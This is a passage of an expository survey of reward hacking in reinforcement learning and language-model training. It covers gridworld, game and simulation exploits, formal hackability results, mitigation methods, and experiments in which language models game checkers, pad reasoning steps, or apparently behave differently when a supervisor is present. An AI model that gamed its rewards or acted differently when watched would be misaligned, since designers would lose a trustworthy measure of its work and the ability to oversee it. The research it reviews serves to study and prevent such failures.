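An agent that returned to each plant every 20 steps would keep about 76 per cent of the plants watered on average. An agent under the bucket sees all of them as watered, but even if every plant was wet when it reached the bucket, only about 22 per cent would still be wet 50 steps later. The bucket earns strictly more reward than the intended task, whereas in the boat race going back and forth only tied with completing laps. Both algorithms that Leike and colleagues trained learned to alter their observations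 instead of watering the tomatoes.

They ask how an agent could know that the bucket is not a clever solution, such as a sprinkler that waters all the plants at once. Inside the cell, both would produce the same observations and reward. The agent would see the difference if it left and found the plants dry, but the reward gives it no reason to leave.

One remedy, which Everitt and others proposed in 2017, is to let the agent learn about a state's reward from outside that state. For example, while the agent is under the bucket, a person watching the garden could report that the plants are dry. With several such sources, the agent can notice and discard a reading that disagrees with the rest. This works only if enough of the sources are reliable.

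The same researchers also considered rewards that are wrong in only a small fraction of states. In that case, the agent can do better by choosing at random among states that score well enough. If 20 states score well enough and one of them is the bucket, the agent ends up under the bucket one time in twenty, whereas an agent that always picks the highest score ends up there every time. However, choosing at random also means that the agent usually misses the best state whose reward is correct.

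Dharna and colleagues describe an agent in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build things. OpenAI researchers rewarded the agent for obtaining items such as a crafting table, which players need to make better tools. The reward program checked for the item in the agent's inventory. However, an item can appear there without having been made if a player clicks on it in the recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment. The agent learned to do this and collected the reward, but then could not make a pickaxe because it had no real table.

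The game did not record these phantom items as crafting events, so a reward based on crafting events would not have counted them. But that reward would also have missed materials the agent collected without crafting, such as wood, which would have to be detected another way. The problem did not arise when the researchers started from a model trained only on the first few minutes of human games. They think this model was less likely to find the glitch by chance because it already had a strong tendency to craft basic items properly.

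### Flowers and waves in Pokémon

Designers sometimes reward an agent for encountering anything new, to encourage exploration where the real goal is far away. Whidden, whose account Dharna and colleagues quote, did this with Pokémon Red, a game in which a player may need tens of thousands of actions to earn a first badge. The program kept a collection of shrunken screen images. At each step it compared the current screen with the collection, and gave a reward if even the closest match differed by more than a threshold θ:

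reward if min over i of d(o, oᵢ) > θ

Here o is the current image, oᵢ is a stored image, and d is the difference between them. The program then added the current image to its collection.

This worked at first, and the agent soon left the starting room and went outdoors. But it then stayed in one part of the first town, where water and flowers moved and other characters walked about. These movements kept producing combinations that the program counted as new.

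The program rewards each image only once, so the maximum total reward depends on how many images the program treats as different. If five characters can each stand in ten places, a single view has up to 100,000 versions. An agent could collect reward from that view for far longer than a training episode lasts.

Whidden raised θ until the animations no longer earned repeated rewards, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map. The threshold has to be larger than the changes that don't matter and smaller than those that do, and there may be no such value. Later in the game, for example, the player has to cut down a small tree that blocks a path. Removing it changes only a small patch of the screen, perhaps less than the waves do.

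Another solution would be to reward new positions on the map, which flowers and waves don't affect. The number of positions is limited, so the total reward would be too. But the agent would earn nothing for talking to a character or winning a battle, both of which the game requires, because neither takes it to a new position. Dharna and colleagues similarly suggest that an agent that saw only that flowers were present, without their exact shape and color, would not have fallen into this trap. They warn that it might find another endless source of novelty in what it could still distinguish.

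### An Oracle that was not there

In one NetHack task, the agent has to find the Oracle, a character several levels down in the dungeon. The agent earns a reward of 50 for succeeding and nothing before that, and earlier methods had made no real progress without human demonstrations. In *Motif*, Klissarov and colleagues (2023) added a second reward based on a language model's judgments. They showed the model pairs of short messages from the game, such as "The door opens", and asked which suggested better play. They trained a reward model on the language model's answers for half a million pairs.

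They also guarded against repetition by dividing the reward for a message by the cube of the number of times it had appeared in the episode. Since 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + … is about 1.2, no message could earn much more in total than it had earned the first time. When they removed this division in a different NetHack task, the agent got stuck in endless loops, seeking out armor and weapons it had no action for using.

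With both rewards, the agent succeeded at the Oracle task about 30 per cent of the time, but it almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of steps until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. It killed the mold, ate it and began to hallucinate, which makes monsters look like other characters. The agent then found a monster and stayed near it without attacking. If the agent survived and the hallucination lasted long enough, the monster came to look like the Oracle. Because the program checked only whether a nearby character looked like the Oracle, it recorded a success.

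This plan can work because appearances keep changing. If each change has a 1 in 400 chance of showing the Oracle, and the agent stays beside one monster for 200 changes, its chance of success is 1 − (399/400)²⁰⁰, or about 39 per cent. Attacking the monster would end the series of changes early.

An agent trained on the task reward alone did not discover the trick. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards can together produce bad behavior that neither produces alone. However, the flaw was in the task's test for success and existed before they added the language model's reward, which made the agent good enough at surviving and fighting to exploit it.

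A second experiment supports this reading. Klissarov and colleagues reworded their instructions to the language model, keeping nearly the same meaning, and trained another agent, which went down the dungeon to look for the real Oracle. The test for success had not changed, so a researcher who tried only the second wording could have concluded that the test was sound.

They also changed the test so that success counted only if the agent was not hallucinating. The agent still solved the task, but less often. This condition removes the known trick, but any other effect that changed how monsters look could defeat it. A program that read the character's true identity from the game's internal state would not depend on appearances.

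### Conditions, sensors and thresholds

Adding a condition is usually the easiest repair, but it excludes only the exploits someone has thought of. After the carbon search put every atom at one point, the physicists changed their model to forbid it. The next search again found very low energies by violating a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. Lehman and colleagues also mention an evolved lens system that met every formal requirement and performed twice as well as the best known designs, but had one lens more than 20 metres thick. Nobody had set a maximum thickness, probably because no human designer would have needed one.

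A different sensor can remove a whole class of exploits, provided the agent can't affect the new reading either. Simulators and games make this fairly easy, because a program can read the exact state of every object. Popov and colleagues point out that on a real robot, even finding the position of the Lego bricks requires extra equipment. A designer who trains in simulation with a reward that depends on exact positions may have to go back to a camera for training on the real robot, and a robot arm can block the camera's view.

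A coarser threshold needs no new equipment or list of exploits, but it discards information. To reduce noise, Klissarov and colleagues set the language model's reward to zero for every message that scored below the median. The lowest-scoring messages included ones about kicking the player's pet kitten, so the cutoff also removed the signal against harming the pet. An agent trained on the resulting reward still killed its pet in about 33 per cent of games. But an agent trained on the game's own score, which gives points for killing the pet, did so in more than 99 per cent.

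## When a flawed measure does harm: theory and experiments

In most of the exploits described so far, the measure ranks two policies in the reverse of the designer's order. For example, an agent under the bucket scores higher than one that waters the tomatoes. Researchers have studied which measures make such reversals possible and how often training leads an agent into one.

### Returns as visit counts

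A policy's return depends only on its visit counts, the expected discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. If F(s, a) is the visit count for action a in state s, and R(s, a) is the reward for taking that action there, the return is the sum over all states and actions:

J = Σ F(s, a) R(s, a)

In a task that never ends, every policy's discounted visit counts add up to 1/(1 − γ). In an undiscounted episode of fixed length, they add up to the number of steps. A policy can therefore change how its visits are distributed but not their total.

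Over 100 steps of the boat race, a boat doing laps moves clockwise out of each of the eight cells 12 or 13 times. A boat going back and forth moves clockwise out of one corner 50 times and moves back 50 times. Both boats enter arrow tiles clockwise 50 times, so their visible rewards are equal, but the second boat's moves cancel out on the hidden measure. In terms of visit counts, a degenerate loop is a policy that concentrates its visits on a few rewarding actions and the moves needed to return to them.

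### The definition of hackability

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of when a proxy can go wrong. Two rewards are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable over a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ such that switching from π to π′ raises the proxy return J₁ and lowers the true return J₂. Otherwise, the rewards are unhackable.

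The lapping boat and the looping boat tie on visible reward, and ties do not count, so these two alone do not make the boat race hackable. But suppose a clumsy boat laps and bumps into a wall on one move in ten. It earns 35 in visible reward and 90 on the hidden measure, while the looping boat earns 50 and 0. Switching from clumsy laps to the loop raises the visible reward and lowers the hidden measure, so the boat race is hackable.

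A pair of rewards is unhackable for uninteresting reasons if one reward is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same return, or if the two are equivalent, meaning they rank all policies in the same order. For example, doubling a reward or adding potential-based shaping to it produces an equivalent reward. Skalse and colleagues proved that every other pair is hackable if the set of policies includes all stochastic policies, which may choose their actions at random.

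### Why almost every proxy is hackable

The argument is simplest if the agent can toss a weighted coin at the start of an episode and then follow one of two policies throughout. Suppose a proxy and a true reward are unhackable and neither is trivial. Some policy must then be best under both, and some policy worst under both. We can scale each reward so that the best policy earns 1 and the worst earns 0. An agent that follows the best policy with probability 0.6 and the worst otherwise then earns 0.6 under both rewards.

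Suppose another policy earns 0.7 under the proxy and 0.5 under the true reward. Switching to it from the coin toss raises the proxy return from 0.6 to 0.7 but lowers the true return from 0.6 to 0.5, so the rewards are hackable. The same argument applies to any policy whose two scaled returns differ, because a coin can be weighted to give a return between them under both rewards. The rewards are therefore unhackable only if every policy's two scaled returns are equal, which makes the rewards equivalent.

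An agent whose choices depend only on its current state cannot remember the result of a coin toss. In a corridor, it can pick left or right at random on every step, but it cannot pick a direction at random once and keep to it, which would produce different behavior. For such agents, Skalse and colleagues used the fact that return is linear in the visit counts. A policy's visit counts are the coordinates of a point, and each reward is a direction in the same space. Return rises as the point moves in that direction.

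Let u₁ and u₂ be the directions of the proxy and the true reward, each scaled to length 1, and let θ be the angle between them. A small step in the direction u₁ − u₂ changes the two returns in proportion to:

u₁ · (u₁ − u₂) = 1 − cos θ

u₂ · (u₁ − u₂) = cos θ − 1

An agent that gives every action some probability can shift its visit counts slightly in any direction the environment permits. Unless θ is 0, it can therefore always take a step that raises the proxy return and lowers the true return.

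Skalse and colleagues showed that the same result holds for the set of all policies that score well on the proxy. A policy slightly short of the best proxy return can still be changed a little in any direction without leaving that set. The result also holds for nearly deterministic policies, such as those that choose one action at least 99 per cent of the time in each state.

### A robot with three rooms

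An agent limited to a finite list of policies may be unable to change its policy by a small amount. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that either cleans or skips each of three rooms, which gives it eight deterministic policies. Its reward is the sum of the values of the rooms it cleans.

| True values of attic, bedroom and kitchen | Proxy values | Reversal among the eight policies |
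|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | none |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | the attic alone scores above the bedroom and kitchen |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | none |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | the attic and bedroom score above the kitchen alone |

A proxy can therefore leave out the kitchen, or ignore moderate differences between rooms, without causing a reversal. Leaving out both the bedroom and the kitchen can cause one, because together they are worth more than the attic.

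These safe cases disappear once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, on a random half of days, and otherwise does nothing earns an average of 0.5 under the proxy in the first row, while one that always cleans only the kitchen earns 0. Their true returns are 0.5 and 1, so the proxy reverses their true ranking.

Skalse and colleagues proved that for any finite list of policies with at least two different sets of visit counts, every true reward has a proxy that is unhackable but neither trivial nor equivalent. Their proof gradually changes the true reward into another that ranks some pair of policies the other way. The returns change smoothly, so the pair must tie before its order reverses, and the reward at the first tie is the proxy. This can leave little freedom in choosing a proxy. In an environment with two states and two actions, the four deterministic policies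 could be listed in 24 orders, but rewards can produce only 12 of them without ties. In each of those 12, exactly one pair of policies can be given equal returns without changing the rest of the order or making all four equal.

A designer can deploy a deterministic policy, but most training methods explore by acting at random, so the policies they produce during training belong to the larger set, which includes stochastic policies.

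### Hackable rewards can be harmless

The last row of the table is hackable, yet a robot that maximises its proxy cleans all three rooms, which is also best under the true reward. The reversal matters only if something stops the robot from cleaning everything. If it has time for either the kitchen or the other two rooms, it will choose the other two and earn a true reward of 2.5 instead of 3.

Hackability therefore does not indicate whether training will reach the worse policy, or how much worse that policy is. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" for this reason. It also treats the two rewards symmetrically, so a pair counts as hackable if some policy does badly on the proxy and very well on the true objective. Training on the proxy may be unlikely to find such a policy. In their example, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change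 along the way. A simple policy of this kind is more worrying because the agent may find it early in training. The designer may then see good results on the true objective and trust the proxy before further training makes things worse.

They suggest that later definitions could ignore small losses of true return, or weight each reversal by its chance of occurring in training. They advise limiting the available policies or the amount of optimisation, and checking a trained policy before using it.

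### Stopping before the objectives part

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues used the geometry of visit counts to explain why a proxy often helps at first and does harm later. The visit counts of all possible policies form a solid with flat faces, whose corners are deterministic policies. Training on the proxy moves the agent through this solid in roughly the proxy's direction. If the true reward's direction is less than 90 degrees from the proxy's, the true return rises too. When the agent reaches a face, it can't go further in that direction and has to move along the face instead, which may lower the true return.

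Suppose a robot decides each day whether to vacuum and whether to tidy a desk. The proxy reward is 2 for vacuuming and 1 for tidying. The owner values vacuuming at 2 but dislikes having papers moved, so tidying is worth −1 to them. An untrained robot does each job on half of all days. Training raises the chance of vacuuming twice as fast as the chance of tidying, because its proxy reward is twice as large.

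| Stage of training | Vacuums | Tidies | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Vacuuming reaches its limit | 100% | 75% | 2.75 | 1.25 |
| End | 100% | 100% | 3 | 1 |

Up to the middle row, the gain from vacuuming outweighs the loss from tidying. After that, only tidying can increase, so the true return falls.

Karwowski and colleagues' remedy is to stop training once the proxy return is rising too slowly for the distance the agent has moved. The designer must first set an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training then stops when:

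(gain in proxy return) / (change in visit counts) < |R| sin θ

Here |R| is the length of the proxy reward, treated as a vector. If the agent moves at an angle φ to the proxy, each unit of movement adds |R| cos φ to the proxy return. The true reward may point up to θ away from the proxy, and so up to φ + θ away from the agent's direction of movement. If φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, or equivalently if cos φ is less than sin θ, the true return could be falling.

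In the example, θ is about 53 degrees, so sin θ is 0.8. If we measure distance in the chances of vacuuming and tidying, |R| is about 2.24 and the threshold is about 1.79. The robot gains 2.24 per unit of movement until vacuuming reaches its limit, and then 1 per unit, which is below the threshold. The rule therefore stops training at the middle row, where the true return is highest.

The rule loses reward when the proxy is better than the designer feared. If the owner did want the desk tidied, stopping at the middle row would give 2.75 instead of 3. Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on thousands of small grids, trees and random environments, using proxies at varying distances from the true reward. Without the rule, the true return rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of cases. The rule prevented every such fall, but it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending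 on the environment. In the other four-fifths of cases, the true return was highest at the end of training, so stopping early could not help.

The guarantee also depends on the angle θ. If the designer sets θ too low, the rule may stop too late or not at all. A designer with an expensive way to check the true reward, such as expert judgement, can use it to estimate θ.

### Larger networks in four simulations

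In earlier experiments, reported in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested what happens when the agent becomes more capable and the proxy stays the same. They used the Atari game Riverraid and simulations of road traffic, the response to COVID-19 and insulin treatment for diabetes. They wrote nine flawed proxies for these environments. Some gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some replaced one quantity with another, and one measured the right quantity in too small an area.

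In one traffic simulation, cars from a side road joined a highway. The agent controlled a few of the cars, and simulated human drivers controlled the rest. The true objective was a short average commute, and the proxy was a high average speed. Agents with small neural networks merged onto the highway and slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped on the side road and never merged.

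Stopping can raise the average speed because most of the cars are already on the highway. If one car merges and all eleven travel at 20 metres per second, the average is 20. If that car stops instead and the other ten travel at 25, the average is about 22.7, but the stopped car never finishes its commute.

Pan and colleagues varied the size of the networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. With five of the nine proxies, the true return fell as the networks grew. In four of those five, the fall was sudden, with a clear change in behaviour at a certain size, so a designer who extended the trend from smaller networks would not have predicted it. In the cases they tried, training for longer, controlling a car's acceleration more finely and testing more of the population for infection also lowered the true return.

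The other four proxies did little harm. In Riverraid, where the player flies a plane and shoots enemies, one proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints. However, some agents found a bug that kept the plane safe by holding it still at the start of the level.

Whether two of the cases count as harmful depends on whose objective is treated as the true one. In the COVID simulation, the proxy left out political cost, and larger networks imposed restrictions before there were visible signs of infection. This kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, which might have pleased some governments. In the diabetes simulation, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true objective was the cost of treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk further but used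 more insulin, and the extra insulin cost more than the hospital visits it avoided.

A proxy can do harm even when it correlates positively with the true reward. Pan and colleagues compared the proxy and true returns over 30 runs of each policy and found a positive correlation in most of the harmful cases. The correlation was weaker after training but often still high. It was negative only when the proxy replaced commute time with speed.

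### Proxies that work under ordinary behaviour

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the objective when agents behave in a familiar way, and they call this behaviour the base policy. They define a correlated proxy as a reward whose correlation r with the true reward is positive over the states and actions that the base policy visits. They call the proxy hackable if a policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy.

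For traffic, their base policy was a standard model of human driving, and higher speed went with shorter commutes under that model. This is compatible with the negative correlation that Pan and colleagues found, because a correlation depends on the behaviour that produced the data, and Pan and colleagues compared whole runs of their own agents.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* compares every pair of policies, whereas this definition compares the policy that results from optimisation with one baseline. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the single-baseline definition less strict, and proves that a proxy corrected by its method is not hackable in this sense. However, whether a policy counts as reward hacking now depends on the baseline. On the hidden measure, a boat that goes back and forth does no worse than one that moves at random,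 but far worse than one that mostly laps, so it counts as reward hacking only when the lapping boat is the baseline.

Laidlaw and colleagues also proved a lower limit on how much a new policy improves on the base policy. Let P be the gain in proxy return and T the gain in true return, each divided by the standard deviation of that reward under the base policy. Then:

T ≥ (1/r) × [P − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

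Here χ² measures how much the new policy's visit counts differ from the base policy's, after both are scaled to add up to 1. It grows very quickly when the new policy concentrates on something the base policy rarely does.

Suppose r is 0.8 and the base policy spends 1 per cent of its time in one small part of the environment. A new policy that spends 2 per cent of its time there, and is otherwise the same, has a χ² of about 0.01, so any proxy gain above about 0.06 standard deviations guarantees a true gain. If the new policy spends half its time there, as it would in a degenerate loop, χ² is about 24 and the proxy gain must exceed about 3 standard deviations. The formula gives no guarantee if the loop uses actions that the base policy never takes.

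The formula suggests training to maximise the proxy return minus a penalty that grows with χ². Laidlaw and colleagues tried this on versions of three of Pan and colleagues' simulations, on a tomato-watering grid and on a chatbot. For the chatbot, the proxy was a small model trained to predict human preferences, and a larger model of the same kind stood in for the true reward. The table gives the median true return over five training runs; higher is better.

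| Task | Base policy | Trained on proxy alone | Trained on proxy with χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| COVID response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin treatment (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tried |

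Agents trained on the proxy alone did much worse than the base policy every time, but agents trained with the penalty always beat it. In traffic and insulin treatment, they improved on the base policy by more than four-fifths as much as agents trained on the true reward. In the COVID simulation they improved by only about a ninth as much, so there the penalty mainly prevented harm.

These figures use the best penalty weight that Laidlaw and colleagues found for each task. The formula suggests a weight, but a designer needs r to calculate it, and measuring r requires some access to the true reward.

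Chatbot developers commonly use a different penalty, which compares the two policies' choices of action in each state. Laidlaw and colleagues found that this can miss large changes in which states the agent reaches. In the insulin simulation, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step looked close to the base policy, but the small differences added up and left the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. With this sort of penalty, agents did not do clearly better than the base policy in the insulin and COVID simulations.

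### How close the loop is to the lap

The boat race is small enough to show what happens when a proxy gives the agent no reason to avoid a bad policy. In *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) trained ten small networks directly on the hidden measure, and all ten learned to lap. They then changed each network's weights in small steps, chosen to make its behaviour as different as possible while keeping its visible return about the same.

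Three of the ten networks went back and forth over a single arrow tile, making no net progress. The two policies earn the same visible return, so a network can switch from the lap to the loop without any change in that return. Three in ten is not an estimate of how often ordinary training would produce this behaviour, because the method was designed to find different behaviour.

### Language models that never saw the reward

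In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the safety gridworlds into text and gave them to language models. Each prompt contained the current grid, the symbol for the agent, the four possible moves and the last few steps. They left the goal and the reward out of the prompts to avoid giving away the answer.

Their episodes lasted 50 steps instead of 100, so a boat could earn at most 25 in visible reward, either by lapping or by going back and forth, and at most 50 on the hidden measure. They list a maximum visible reward of about 50, but that fits the original 100 steps. The average number of clockwise entries to arrow tiles, which is at most 25, can also be calculated from the visible reward.

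| Model | Visible reward | Hidden measure | Clockwise entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −18.98 | −14.00 | 10.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.94 | −9.06 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, told to complete laps | 6.82 | 21.96 | 18.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 9.43 | 12.66 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.07 | 48.42 | 24.7 |

Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a version of the model that reasons at length before each move, completed laps almost perfectly. In an episode that Çağatan and Zhao show in detail, GPT-5-mini began moving back and forth between two cells after step 36. It continued even after describing this pattern in its written reasoning. Çağatan and Zhao call this an exploit loop that collects reward without progress.

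The scores do not support the idea that GPT-5-mini was maximising reward. It earned 9.43, while the model that did the intended task earned 24.07. It would have earned 25 by going back and forth from the start. The prompt also didn't mention a reward, so the model had none to maximise. Its average is what one would expect from a boat that makes some progress, loses its way and sometimes gets stuck. Asking the model for more reasoning raised the hidden score to 21.2, which Çağatan and Zhao consider comparable to 12.66, although it is two-thirds higher.

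The researchers also tested whether the poor scores arose because the prompt left out the goal. Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.06 to 21.96, closing a little over half of the gap to Qwen3-235B-Thinking. They conclude that the missing goal is not the main problem, because the Thinking model scored higher than that without being told the goal. The test shows that knowing the goal isn't enough for the weaker model. But they call its original behaviour "a clear exploit", which is hard to reconcile with a visible reward of −19.94. Both scores rose once the model was told the goal, which suggests that it had been confused about the task.

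A good hidden score can be misleading too. In another grid, the agent may have to pass over a tile that can shut it down, and the hidden score measures whether it avoids being shut down. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored well because it mistook the tile for an object to collect and walked onto it.

### Training on the visible reward

Çağatan and Zhao then trained four smaller models, with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward. They used GRPO, an algorithm that has the model make several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score better than the others. Before training, all four earned between −24 and −36 in visible reward in the boat race. During training, all four learned to go back and forth over one arrow tile.

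At 7 and 14 billion parameters, the visible reward reached about 22, which means about 24 clockwise entries out of a possible 25. The hidden measure ended near 0. Unlike GPT-5-mini, these models collected nearly all the available reward without making progress. The largest model's run stopped before its scores had settled, because of cost.

Çağatan and Zhao attribute the result to a lack of exploration. They think the models never tried a lap because they were competent enough to find a nearby reward at once. That may be true, but trying a lap would not have helped much, because a lap earns no more than the loop, and better exploration can only help if it finds a policy that scores higher.

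A grid with a supervisor is a better test of capability, because the wrong policy earns the most visible reward. The agent can reach a goal by a short path across a forbidden tile or by a longer path around it. Crossing the tile carries a penalty of 30, but the visible reward omits this penalty in the half of episodes without a supervisor. In those episodes, the short path earns 47 in visible reward and 17 on the hidden measure, while the long path earns 41 on both. The best policy under the visible reward takes the long path when the supervisor is present and the short path otherwise, for an average visible reward of 44.

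Two of the three runs of the 7-billion-parameter model scored about 25 on visible reward and 10 on the hidden measure. The 14-billion-parameter model scored about 40 and 25. An agent that always took the short path would average 32 in visible reward, so the larger model must often have taken the long path when the supervisor was present. The gap of 15 between its two scores equals what crossing the tile in every unsupervised episode would produce. The larger model did better on both measures, but apparently by behaving differently when supervised, which is the fault this grid was built to detect.

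Prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed this outcome. Neither a longer record of past moves nor an algorithm that assigned credit to individual steps prevented it.

Some failures also came from the time penalty, as with the wolf that ran into rocks. On an island where entering the water ends the episode, the smaller models learned to walk into the water, apparently treating it as the goal. The largest model learned to reach the real goal in one run but not in others.

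### A supposed hack that lost reward

Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, tested language models on several of the same grids without changing their weights. The models received a description of how the grid worked and planned a whole episode at once. In the 20-step boat race, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed laps by default, earning the maximum visible reward of 10 and scoring 20 on the hidden measure.

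Gallego then let the model review its attempts and their visible rewards, and rewrite its own instructions. After three rounds, its median visible reward over three runs had fallen to −5, and the hidden measure to −10. The model is better described as having drawn the wrong lesson from its attempts. Gallego says it used reflection to hack the reward, but the visible reward fell by 15 points. At least one of the three runs kept the original laps.

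The same method did produce gaming in a grid where a box blocks the way to the goal. Pushing the box into a corner is quicker than moving it aside, but it is irreversible, and the hidden measure penalises it. The safe route earned 43 on both measures. With fixed instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned 44 in visible reward and 38 on the hidden measure. After it reflected on the visible reward, its visible reward rose to 45 and its score on the hidden measure fell to 35.

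### When models are slow to find an exploit

Training may not find an exploit even when it would raise the reward. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an attempt to produce reward hacking deliberately, in order to study how to detect and prevent it. The researchers created about 750 coding problems, with 26 kinds of flaw in the programs that check the answers. Some flaws were easy to exploit, such as a checker that accepted any program containing a particular comment. Each problem contained a hint from which a model could in principle work out the flaw.

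They trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and tried many variations of the method. The models learned to exploit the flaws very slowly, if at all, unless prompted to look for exploits. In one run, the difference between the flawed checker's reward and a secure checker's reward grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself. Even this slow growth overstates the gaming, because some of the difference came from genuine but faulty attempts that passed weak tests.

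If a model tries an exploit in one of every 1,000 attempts, and the algorithm compares attempts in groups of four, only about one group in 250 contains an exploit to reinforce. Even in that group, the exploit has no advantage over an honest solution that also passes. In the boat race, by contrast, a boat can find the loop just by moving forward and then back.

The researchers next trained models directly on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 (32 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (20 billion) each succeeded about 35 per cent of the time. When not asked, GPT-OSS still used exploits about 25 per cent of the time, and Qwen less than 5 per cent. Qwen was about as able to find the flaws as GPT-OSS but used them less readily when not asked, so a designer who tested a flawed checker only on Qwen could easily have concluded that the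 checker was safe.

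## Step scores and test results as rewards for language models

Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems, because a program can check the results. Each attempt at a problem is an episode, and the simplest reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. This reward does not show which step went wrong.

Some developers therefore add a shaping reward for each step of the reasoning. This reward is a score from a process reward model, a second network that estimates whether the step is correct. Training then adds up the scores.

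### Adding up step scores

When the reward is the sum of step scores, it grows with the number of steps as well as their quality. A step that restates the question is correct, so it scores well, and the model can keep raising its reward by adding such steps.

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and tested it on MATH, a set of competition problems. When they added step scores to the reward for a correct answer, the model learned to fill its answers with short, useless steps. Eventually some steps were a single word or an emoji.

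The process reward model gave these steps low scores. In an answer that Gao and colleagues reproduce, they scored between 0.12 and 0.20, while the early steps scored more than 0.9. But scores run from 0 to 1, so even a bad step adds to the total. A correct answer was worth 5 in their experiments, so about 25 to 42 of these useless steps added as much reward as a correct answer. The reproduced answer had a total return of 146.

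A fixed penalty per step discourages only steps that score less than the penalty. With a penalty of 0.5, adding an emoji as a step lowers the total reward, but repeating a sound step that scores 0.95 still raises it by 0.45. Gao and colleagues padded correct solutions with repetition and found that the padded version could still score higher, whether they applied a step penalty or divided the rewards by the solution's length.

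They proposed two other changes. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each score and then replaces any positive result with 0:

Clip: min(r_k − η, 0)

Here r_k is the score of step k. Good steps earn nothing and poor ones lose reward, so padding cannot raise the total. Delta subtracts the next step's score from the current one:

Delta: r_k − r_(k+1)

The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets 0 because the reward for a correct answer already covers it. These rewards cancel in the same way as those from a potential, so they add up to the score of the first step.

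| Reward during training | MATH problems solved |
|---|---|
| No further training | 24.9% |
| Correct answer only | 30.6% |
| Correct answer and summed step scores | 11.2% |
| Correct answer and Clip | 30.3% |
| Correct answer and Delta | 30.7% |
| Correct answer, Clip and Delta together | 31.4% |

The figure for summed scores comes from the first pass through the training data, and the model got worse after that. Clip and Delta removed the harm, but the step scores then improved this model's result by less than one percentage point over the correct-answer reward alone. Gao and colleagues also report gains over that reward on most measures for five other models.

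### One answer under four rules

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, replaced the sum with the minimum, so the worst step decides the value of the whole answer. They took the idea from researchers who use process reward models to choose the best of several finished answers, and who usually rank the answers by their lowest step score.

The table applies the four rules to invented scores, with η = 0.9 for Clip and no reward for a correct answer.

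| Answer | Step scores | Sum | Clip | Delta | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three useful steps | 0.9, 0.6, 0.8 | 2.3 | −0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| The same, with the first step written three times | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.8 | 4.1 | −0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Three steps, with a mistake in the second | 0.9, 0.2, 0.3 | 1.4 | −1.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| One irrelevant sentence | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |

Only the sum rewards repetition. Delta gives the sound answer and the mistaken one the same total, because both start with a step that scores 0.9. Delta can still teach the model something, because the training algorithm credits each step with the rewards from that step onwards. From the second step on, the rewards total 0.6 in the sound answer and 0.2 in the mistaken one. Each step before the last therefore receives credit equal to its own score, however many steps follow.

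The Clip and minimum rules both favour the irrelevant sentence because it is short, and each additional step can lower the total reward but never raise it. The wolf ran into a rock for a similar reason. In Gao and colleagues' training, the reward of 5 for a correct answer outweighed this incentive.

### What the minimum fixed and what it left

Cheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on about 8,000 mathematics problems. When the reward was the sum of a process reward model's scores for each solution step, the run collapsed at training step 25. The reward model gave higher scores to steps that planned a solution than to steps that attempted one, so the language model learned to plan without solving anything. By training step 80, its average score on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 before training to about 30.

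Using the minimum of the same step scores produced a good model without any correct answers. Its five benchmark scores average 48.3, although Cheng and colleagues list the average as 49.3. A model trained only on whether its final answers were correct also averaged 48.3. Training with step scores took about 30 per cent as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on one of the benchmarks.

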